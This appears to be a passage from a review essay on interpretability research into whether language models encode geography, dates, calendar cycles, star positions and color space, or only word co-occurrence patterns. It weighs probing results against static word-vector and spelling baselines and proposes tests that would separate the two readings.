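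This is better evidence of use than any available for cities, because the output moves to a chosen value instead of only getting worse. Modell fitted the same kind of structure to American places but steered only the dates.

### The night sky as a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for the positions of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulas and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about closeness, such as "in star atlases X lies close to" and "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations at the last token. They tested seven open models with 32 billion to 235 billion parameters, including Mistral Large 2, Llama-3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All seven are assistants, not base models, though human ratings are unlikely to have taught them much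 about where stars are.

Their probe is much smaller than Gurnee and Tegmark's. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the top eight and fitted a linear map from those eight numbers to a point on a sphere of radius 1, with the coordinates

sin δ, cos δ · sin α, cos δ · cos α

where δ is the object's declination, the sky's equivalent of latitude, and α its right ascension, the equivalent of longitude. For each object, they fitted the map on the other 187 and predicted the one they had left out.

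In every model except gpt-oss-120b, the best layers gave an R² between 0.65 and 0.85 and a median error between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees. Betelgeuse and Rigel, at opposite corners of Orion, are about 19 degrees apart, so the map tends to put a star in the right part of the sky but often in a neighboring constellation.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the distances between objects in the activations. The coordinates of the sphere contributed a good deal and right ascension contributed nothing, which suggests that the models had not simply absorbed the coordinates that star catalogs print. Right ascension runs from 0 to 360 degrees, so a flat chart of the catalog coordinates would put stars at 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite edges, even though they are close together in the sky. Chen and colleagues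 had noticed the same problem with longitude, since 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west are one line. When they scored probes by distance over the globe instead of by squared error in degrees, GPT-Neo's cities formed a more recognizable map.

The activations encode the sky as it appears from the ground, which is also how people describe it, rather than a three-dimensional map of space. A star's distance from the center of the sphere had no consistent relation to its distance from Earth. An object's distance from the center depended mainly on whether it was a star or a constellation, and to a lesser extent on how often people write about it.

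### When the sentence is about something else

Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the experiment with general sentences, such as "the name of X comes from", "X is composed mainly of" and "the age of X is estimated to be". The top eight directions then contained almost no information about position. The top 32 contained a weak trace, which faded in later layers.

This appears to fail the invariance test. Rigel's actual position is the same whatever the sentence, but the state that encoded that position no longer does so.

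A reasonable defense is that the researchers read the activations at the end of the sentence, where the network is about to choose a word and a star's position doesn't help complete "the name of Rigel comes from". Gurnee and Tegmark read theirs at the name, where a question about location made no difference. The position might still be present at the token "Rigel", or in directions beyond the top 32. And constancy only requires a system to represent the same position for a star whenever it represents one.

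The 25 sentences about closeness offer some evidence of that. The researchers scored the map on all 4,700 combinations of sentence and object, so the wording can't have shifted the positions much. However, the evidence is weaker because they had started with more varied sentences and kept the type that gave better results, and because phrases like "sits beside" and "is adjacent to" are nearly the same condition.

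The textual reading explains both results more simply. At the end of "the closest constellation to Rigel is", the network has to make words like Lepus and Eridanus probable. If Rigel is replaced with Saiph, Orion's other foot, the words that should be probable are almost the same. States that lead to similar next words are likely to be similar themselves, and if the lists of neighbors overlap as they do in the sky, the states will form a sphere. When the question is about a star's age, different words become probable, so the sphere disappears. On this reading, the model needs to know only which objects people mention as neighbors.

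Berdnikov and Liokumovich are open to such an explanation. They chose sentences about closeness, hoping to bring out what they call "textual proximity", and they ask how much of their result follows from the principle in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that words for nearby places occur together more often.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) reports something similar from relational reasoning tasks. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, even between invented names. But they mostly stored the relations as links between pairs and combined them when needed, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system beforehand. If star positions work the same way, the sphere is a by-product of many links and appears when the model uses them to process a sentence.

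### Answers more precise than the map

Several of the models can write out reasoning before they answer. When the researchers asked these models directly for the right ascension and declination of the stars, galaxies, nebulas and clusters, the models located most of them to within one degree, whereas the sphere in the activations is off by 12 degrees at best. Even gpt-oss-120b, the model in which the sphere is hardest to find, located over 70% of the objects to within a degree. Putting the sentences in the format OpenAI had trained it on made its sphere even harder to find.

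Some of the imprecision must come from the probe, which works with eight numbers per sentence and 187 examples. But results from gpt-oss-120b suggest that a model can give precise coordinates even when its activations contain little of a sphere. It probably recalls the coordinates as strings of digits from catalogs in its training data. Similarly, the taxi network trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions, although researchers could find hardly any map in it.

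So the models don't seem to get their coordinates from the sphere, though it might still help them answer questions about closeness. A researcher could test this by shifting the activations for Rigel to the position of Vega, in the constellation Lyra, and checking whether the model then names constellations next to Lyra. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't change any activations, and they list the role of the sphere among their open questions.

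### How the tests have gone

| Test | Places on Earth | Dates | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ahead of static vectors, mostly by sorting places into countries | ahead of averaged word vectors, level with a static vector for each person | not run |
| Invariance | holds across questions and types of place, weaker after random tokens | holds across questions, weaker across types of work | holds across 25 similar sentences, lost on general ones |
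| Contrast | not run | not run | not run |
| Use | pushing a city away ruins answers, correcting it barely helps | edits move the stated year toward the target | not run |
| Separation | not run | not run | follows the sphere, not the catalog's flat chart |

The one separation result is weak, because both the sky and descriptions of neighboring stars would produce a sphere. It is evidence only against the idea that the models copied a table of coordinates.

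The contrast row is empty because the researchers removed the cases that would fill it. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped most repeated names of American cities and counties, and Chen and colleagues attached a region to every city so that London, Ontario, would not be confused with London, England. These were sensible ways to get clean labels, but without places that share a name, the datasets can't show whether a model uses anything besides the name to locate a place.

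The evidence that models use the information in their activations looks strongest for dates, and it would be easy to test whether that information tracks the date itself or the vocabulary associated with it. The film *Grease* came out in 1978 but is set in the late 1950s, so people writing about it mention drive-in cinemas, leather jackets and early rock and roll. The date read from a model's activations would be near 1978 if the model tracks the film's release, and about twenty years too early if it tracks the vocabulary.

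## Maps and calendars recovered from word co-occurrence alone

If a language model's layout of the world comes only from the words people use about places, a much simpler summary of those words should contain a similar layout. According to Barenholtz, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities in 2009 using latent semantic analysis, which compresses counts of the words in each passage. Later teams predicted the coordinates, population and GDP of cities and countries from static word vectors. In 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a widely used set of static vectors.

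Gurnee and Tegmark cited the 2021 result but objected that it covered only a few hundred cities and small models. Their own lists were much longer, but they did not try static vectors on them, so Barenholtz did.

### Word vectors on the Llama-2 lists

Barenholtz used two of the six lists, places worldwide and historical figures. He kept the original type of probe and the original split into training and test names, but replaced Llama-2's activations with the average of the static vectors of the words in each name. He tried three published sets of vectors: GloVe, trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news text; Word2Vec, trained on about 100 billion words of news; and fastText.

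For places, GloVe reached an R² of 0.50, Word2Vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. For year of death, GloVe reached 0.50, Word2Vec 0.42 and fastText 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the same Llama-2 model.

To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words, excluding country names and other geographical terms, whose GloVe vectors were closer to the names of places at one end of the map than at the other. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western ones to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and southern ones to "dengue" and "mozambican". The similarity of a single word to a place's name can correlate with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words gives a position. British spelling reflects schooling and colonial history, and it is a clue to longitude only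 because American spelling prevails in the west.

### One vector for each place

Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name is crude and gives any two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each article in the English Wikipedia. Its developers trained each vector to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles linked with it. So two towns called Paris have different vectors, though neither changes with context.

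Article vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The table compares all the methods on those items only. The correlations measure how well a probe orders items within one country or one century.

| Input to the probe | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Within countries | Figures: R² | Median error | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
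| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

The article vectors match Llama-2 on year of death, within the margin of error, but Llama-2 is clearly better on places. If the article vectors are the baseline in Garg's formula, Llama-2 closes about 48% of the remaining gap for latitude, (0.89 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79), and 52% for longitude, but at most a tenth for year of death.

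Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates. That is true of R², but the median error is twice as large for the article vectors. R² depends on the sum of squared errors, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. Suppose one probe misses ten towns by 20 degrees each, and another misses nine of them by 5 degrees and the tenth by 60. Their squared errors sum to 4,000 and 3,825, so their R² is nearly the same, but the second probe's median error is a quarter as large. Pythia seems to resemble the second probe, placing most towns fairly well and some badly.

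Before the first layer, Llama-2 represents a name only as looked-up vectors for its tokens. A probe on the average of these vectors scores between 0.52 and 0.60, about the same as static word vectors, so most of Llama-2's advantage arises as the layers process the name. Much of that processing may be identifying which place or person the name refers to, since static vectors score much closer to Llama-2 when that information is supplied, as it is with the article vectors.

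Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. The article vectors come with the identity of each place, which a language model has to infer, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists. He argues that they show that associations attached to the right entity are enough for most of the probes' accuracy. Items with article vectors are also easier for every method. Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with article vectors and 0.70 on places without them.

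### The right country and the right century

Barenholtz also scored a predictor that assigns each place the average coordinates of its country. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Differences between places in the same country therefore account for only about 4% of the variance in latitude. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century has an R² that rounds to 1.00, because a century is a small part of the period the list covers. On these lists, a higher R² almost entirely reflects better sorting of places into countries and people into centuries.

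The correlations in the table measure how well each method orders places within a country and people within a century. For places, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A method that predicted only the country's average would score 0. Llama-2 scores 0.36 for latitude, which is better than any other method but not high. No method orders people within a century much better than chance.

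The within-country detail in Llama-2's predictions can make them less accurate. When Barenholtz replaced each predicted latitude with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Shared vocabulary makes it easy to tell countries apart but is much less useful for determining whether a town is in the north or south of its country.

The weak order within countries comes partly from the probe, however. The probe minimizes total squared error, and fitting the 4% of the variance that lies within countries barely reduces that error. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. As expected, the new probe could no longer place towns on the world map, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

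He then removed whatever the static word vectors could still predict, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size instead barely changed the correlations. So Llama-2's activations contain a moderately good layout of towns within countries, and averaged word vectors account for only part of it. This seems to me stronger evidence for something like a map than the headline R², though Barenholtz gives it little weight in his conclusions. The article vectors might contain a similar hidden layout, but he ran the analysis only on the two language models.

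### Whole continents left out

Barenholtz also left out one continent at a time, and every method did worse than a constant guess. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe.

When the probe was trained without the Americas and tested on them, its median error in longitude for Llama-2 was 153 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when the test places came from all continents. Longitude is hard to predict in this test because most of the Americas lies west of nearly all the places in the training data. Longitude also jumps at 180 degrees, as Chen and colleagues noticed, so a representation that placed Alaska just beyond Siberia would get a large error. A fairer test would have the probe predict points on a sphere, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did for the stars.

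Latitude has no such jump, and Africa's latitudes fall within the range that the other continents cover. Llama-2's median latitude error for Africa was still 20 degrees, compared with 3 in the ordinary test. For Asia, it was 6.5. The design of the test therefore explains only part of the failure, which varies by continent.

Barenholtz sorted the historical figures by year of death, cut the list into five equal blocks and left out each block in turn. Pooled over the blocks, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors. The article vectors had matched Llama-2 in the ordinary test, but here they did worse than guessing the average, while Llama-2 did slightly better.

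The errors were largest at the two ends of the list, where a probe has to predict dates outside the range it was trained on. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest block and 337 for the latest. For the three middle blocks it was 133, 108 and 97 years, close to its usual 101. A timeline in the model would explain the smaller errors in the middle blocks, but so would a gradual change in vocabulary, because people who died in 1500 share some words with those who died in 1300 and others with those who died in 1700.

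Barenholtz lists further limits. The largest model he tested was Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, while the strongest claims concern much larger models. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so it probably understates what word associations can provide. His comparisons also cover only what a probe can read, so they don't address experiments that edit activations.

### What the spelling of a name gives away

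The table shows the spelling floor Garg computed for each of the six lists, and what share of the gap above it Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recover.

| List | Spelling floor (R²) | Share recovered, 7 billion weights | Share recovered, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
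| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling does slightly better than averaged word vectors, both for places worldwide and for historical figures, even though the word vectors draw on billions of words. Garg's predictor learns from tens of thousands of training names which letter sequences belong where, and it can combine them nonlinearly. It also handles names made of rare words, which Barenholtz had to leave out because they have no word vector. Averaged word vectors are therefore a lenient baseline here, and the article vectors are the baseline to beat.

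For New York City, Garg suggests that the names give the answer away, because many contain a borough or a number.

Songs, films and books have the lowest floor, and the probes close most of the gap above it. Garg notes that the original train-test split keeps all of a creator's works on the same side, so spelling cues from one creator's titles may not transfer to another's. Barenholtz did not run word vectors on this list, which still lacks a word-association baseline. The best evidence that models use dates comes from the same list, where editing activations changed the year the model wrote. Article vectors for the creators would be a natural baseline, since an article on a singer tends to mention other singers of the same period.

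### Months and weekdays on a circle

Months and weekdays are easier to study than towns because there are few of them and people agree on their order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange them in circles. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped entries that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group of entries put the days on a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. Mistral 7B had both circles too.

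Engels and colleagues also gave the models calendar problems, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems. Mistral solved 125 and 31. GPT-2 solved 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the better models use the circle, the researchers moved the state for the starting day to another day's position on it and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. However, Feucht and others (2026) report that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites that work as showing that a model can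 have a circle without computing with it.

Engels and colleagues had also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday on Mistral's circle and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents the continuous passage of time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

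They then moved the model's state for a day halfway toward that of the day before or after and had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large move along a separate direction, which distinguishes late times from early ones, shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

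In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the states for all seven days together and left their arrangement almost unchanged. Once the researchers subtracted this shift, the states fell into seven clusters with little in between. This is a mild form of invariance, since the relations among the days hold across many contexts. The clusters don't favor either reading. We would expect them if the states represented only seven words, but weekdays are themselves separate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

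### Deriving the circle from word counts

A circle of months looks like something that a model could learn only by working out how the calendar goes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that it also follows from counting words. Their theory covers static word vectors, which depend on how often each pair of words occurs close together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the two words. The score for the pair is

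Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

A pair that occurs together as often as chance would have it scores 0. A pair that does so three times as often scores 1, and no score can exceed 2. Programs such as Word2Vec in effect look for vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as possible. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.)

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence score of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. March and April, for example, would have the same score as September and October. Karkada and colleagues find that this holds well in Wikipedia, where the scores fall roughly exponentially with distance.

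Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose that a season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors and 0.2 with the season opposite:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

We can find vectors with these dot products by using the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of four numbers, one per season, and multiplying it by the table only changes its scale, by a factor called the eigenvalue.

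The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. When the matrix multiplies this pattern, the winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the autumn row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, also has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The other two patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2.

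Each pattern supplies one coordinate of every season's vector. To get it, scale the pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 0.74, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.8 give:

- winter: (0.63, 0)
- spring: (0, 0.63)
- summer: (−0.63, 0)
- autumn: (0, −0.63)

The four seasons lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.63. The last pattern adds only ±0.22. As a check, the dot product of the full winter and spring vectors is 0.74² + 0 + 0 − 0.22² = 0.5, which matches the table.

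Whatever the exact scores, both contrasts have the same eigenvalue, which is the score of a season with itself minus its score with the opposite season. The points therefore form a circle rather than an ellipse. The circle stands out as long as neighboring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

The same calculation for twelve months gives twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, whereas four points could just as well be the corners of a square. Additional, smaller coordinates go through two, three or more cycles a year.

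### From calendars to timelines and maps

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve with similar waves along it. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that each pair's score depends only on the distance between the two states. Under this assumption, the largest patterns vary slowly across the country. The researchers found similar patterns in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

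The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from vectors that have no axis for either. The probe adds up waves of different lengths until the sum approximates a straight line. The bound on its squared error falls in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe uses. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many coordinates for years and four times as many for places. This fits Modell's finding that other functions of a place are easier to read from Llama-2 than latitude or longitude.

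The fit is imperfect in places, for reasons specific to text. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar internal states, because the model processes each digit as a separate token. One of Gemma's patterns for the U.S. states mainly picked out two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

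"May" is also a common verb, so its single static vector mixes the two meanings and falls out of line with the other months. The researchers had to exclude it when they looked for the circle of months. In Gemma, a prompt such as "The month of the year is May" makes the meaning clear, and the months form a better circle as the layers process the sentence. Separating the two meanings is a small contrast test that a language model can pass and a static vector can't.

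### When the months never meet

The months still form a circle without the data on how often they occur together. In the same paper, the researchers set the score of every pair of months to 0, as if the months occurred together only by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers each for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. The months, again without May, formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original scores. The abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers changed only the scores and left the text alone.

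Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Words that occur near the same words get similar vectors, so December and January end up close together through "ski" and many other words, even if they never appear in the same sentence. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

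Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favorite time, tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages 0 over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

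P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the gap between the two favorite times. So the symmetry that the researchers had first assumed follows from a shared cause. Thousands of seasonal words repeat the same pattern, and the eigenvalues behind the circle grow with the number of these words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months, out of 625 million in the whole table, therefore has little effect.

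Barenholtz found something similar with emotions. He used short stories written by a language model that was told not to name the character's emotion or use a synonym for it. Averaged word vectors still identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing.

The result about months fits the textual reading, because the whole derivation uses only word counts. The circle survives because the pattern extends across much of the vocabulary, so it is still a textual regularity, though a broad one.

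A defender of the other reading can point out that the explanation depends on the time of year. People write about skiing in January because snow falls in January, so vectors that recover this common cause reflect more than which words appear near each other. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that a network might learn such a model of the process behind its text. But t is a variable in a model of word counts, and the counts would be the same whether it stood for the season itself or for the topics people bring up at that time of year.

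The experiment also does not test invariance, because Karkada and colleagues varied the statistics from which they computed the vectors, not the word "January."

### Cases that would pull words and world apart

How much a language model improves on simpler baselines depends on the property. Llama-2 places towns much more precisely than any static vectors do, and it captures some of their arrangement within countries, which averaged word vectors do not. For year of death, it is barely ahead of vectors that record only what an article appears alongside. It predicts release dates far better than a baseline that uses only spelling, but nobody has compared it with word associations on this task. Months and weekdays form circles in static vectors too, so finding the circle in a language model adds little.

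The separation test is still missing. Barenholtz calls for one using items "whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbors would suggest". His data would allow a first attempt, because he has predictions from both Llama-2 and the article vectors for the same 5,984 places. Half of the article vectors' predictions are off by more than 2,448 km. For the places the vectors misplace most, he could check whether Llama-2's errors lean in the same direction. If they do, the model is probably relying on similar associations. Otherwise, it has better information, though that may come from richer associations.

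Hand-picked cases would make a sharper test. Stanley, the capital of the Falkland Islands, lies at about 58 degrees west, but its residents use British spelling, which is associated with eastern places in Barenholtz's data. Cayenne, a South American city with French institutions, and *Grease*, a 1978 film described in the vocabulary of the 1950s, would test the same thing.

The kinks in the word vectors at the world wars offer a similar test for dates. The years from 1939 to 1945 are no further apart than any others, but people write about them differently. If a language model's states for those years are bent in the same way, the states reflect how people write about the years, not how far apart the years are.

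The seasons could show what the latent variable stands for. January is midsummer in Melbourne, but text written mostly about the northern hemisphere links it to winter through words like "ski". A researcher could compare the model's state at "January" after a sentence set in Melbourne and after one set in Oslo. Any part of the state that represents the month should stay the same, and any part that represents the season should move to the opposite side of the circle.

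## Color relations learned from text

Researchers can check a model's states for cities against a map. For color words they need a map of the colors, and most of them use CIELAB, a standard space that gives every color three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two, a* and b*, run from green to red and from blue to yellow. The distance between two colors is

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

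In the CIELAB color space, the purest red on a computer screen lies at about (53, 80, 67), the web color orange at (75, 24, 79) and the purest blue at (32, 79, −108). Red is therefore about 61 units from orange and 176 from blue, and most people would also judge it closer to orange.

### Color words in BERT and its relatives

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this layout in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that process a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The color words came from an earlier survey in which speakers of American English named chips from the Munsell chart, a standard set of color samples. Each chip has known CIELAB coordinates, so each word can be placed in that color space.

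"Crimson" and "yellow" tend to occur in different sentences, so the researchers also used controlled contexts, in which every color word appears in the same set of sentences.

The first of two comparisons between CIELAB and the activations, representational similarity analysis, involves no fitting. For a word such as "red", it ranks the other color words by their distance from "red" in CIELAB and again by their distance in the activations. Kendall's τ then measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If CIELAB gives orange, pink, yellow, blue and the activations give pink, orange, yellow, blue, five of the six pairs agree, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score is the average τ over the color words.

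The second method is a linear probe like the one for latitude, but with three outputs, one per CIELAB coordinate. The probe can pick out a few directions that encode color and ignore the rest of the activations, while the first method uses the full activations.

Both methods found a statistically significant match between the spaces, though *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes it as modest. Warm colors such as red and yellow fitted better on average than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues trace part of the difference to usage: how often a word occurs in fixed phrases and which grammatical roles it fills. This supports the textual reading, because people use the words "red" and "blue" differently, while nothing about CIELAB makes blue harder to place than red.

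### Nearly a million color names

Most of the names in that study were single words. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) used 953,522 colors from a website where anyone can name a color. The names were in English and up to five words long, such as "mathematically perfect purple" and "mysterious skyscape". BERT, RoBERTa and T5 matched the color space poorly on these names, and the match got worse as the names became more subjective.

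Static word vectors did well compared with the models. Loyola and colleagues call fastText a strong baseline both on their own data and in Abdou and colleagues' study.

The models did much better at comparisons. After about nine examples, they had to complete sentences such as "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper" by choosing among 81 comparatives like "darker" and "deeper". They often ranked the right one first, even for subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models keep some structure that doesn't carry over into color space. But a model could often guess the answer from the names alone. For example, the expected answer for "light forest greenish" compared with "dead field green" is "lighter".

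The same three researchers tested six newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Five were text-only (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B), and the sixth, PaliGemma 2, was also trained on images. They scored the models with centered kernel alignment, which compares two complete tables of pairwise similarities and equals 1 when they match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layer and between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last one.

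For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the layer that best matched color space was layer 0 in every sample. Layer 0 holds only the looked-up token vectors, which the researchers averaged over the description. The best match therefore came from what amounts to static word vectors, and later processing made it worse. For places, by contrast, most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors arose during later processing.

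Descriptions containing a basic color term, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41 at best, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". In the 2023 study, including a color word made little difference. The linear fit for BERT averaged 0.40 for names with a color word and 0.38 for names without. Much of the difference between the studies is probably due to their methods, since a linear map can recover the color yellow from "banana" even when the overall layout of the representations has little to do with color.

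Loyola and colleagues also report that a linear probe on Mistral's sixth layer classifies descriptions as warm or cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, and they conclude that a layer's match to CIELAB predicts how useful it is for color tasks. The evidence for this is thin. They cite a correlation of 0.70 between match and accuracy across Llama's layers, but the average size of the 120 correlations they computed was 0.38. Only 15 were significant, when about six would be expected by chance. They did not change any activations, so the study does not show whether the models use any of this structure.

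### Naming colors in a rotated space

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, studied the outputs of GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion weights. They gave it about 60 or 70 examples of color names paired with RGB codes, the three numbers from 0 to 255 that set the red, green and blue light of a screen. Red, for example, was paired with (255, 0, 0). The model then had to name the color for a code given without a name. The full set contained 367 colors.

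Web pages contain many tables of color codes and names, so the model could have memorized the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated all the points by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around a fixed axis, which gave every name a different code but kept the distances between colors the same. They compare this with being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will take west for south, because you know how the directions are related. A model relying on a memorized table would fail in the rotated space, while one that had learned how color names are related could still succeed. As a further control, they assigned the names to codes at random, which destroys the relations.

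In one version, the examples were spread across the whole color space. In the harder version, the examples were the six primary and secondary colors plus colors from one region, such as the reds, and the test colors came from outside that region. An answer counted as correct if it formed part of the true name, so "red" was accepted for "deep tuscan red". The researchers also scored exact matches.

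| Examples drawn from | Scoring | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole space | part of the name | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| the whole space | exact name | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| one region | part of the name | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| one region | exact name | 19% | 20% | 8% |

Patel and Pavlick's main text gives "over 40%" for the harder version, but that figure belongs to the easier one.

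GPT-3 was almost as accurate after the rotation, so it was not relying on memorized pairs of codes and names. Without any examples, it named only 7.3% of the codes correctly. The smaller GPT-2 models in the study never exceeded 16%. GPT-3's mistakes also tended to be close to the correct color. The color it named was on average 96 units from the right one in RGB space, compared with 175 for a color word picked at random.

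The 42% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that knew nothing about color could score well by finding the listed code closest to the new one and repeating its name. For example, "red" counts as correct when the answer is "dark red". This method works just as well after a rotation, but it would score zero when only exact names count, because the test names are not on the list. GPT-3 still got 19% of the exact names right, far more than guessing among hundreds of names would give. But it also got 8% with random codes, which is hard to explain because there was nothing to infer. The safest reading is that GPT-3 had learned some relations among color names from text and could match them to relations among numbers. It could have learned them from sentences saying that navy is a dark blue.

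### Asking models how alike two colors are

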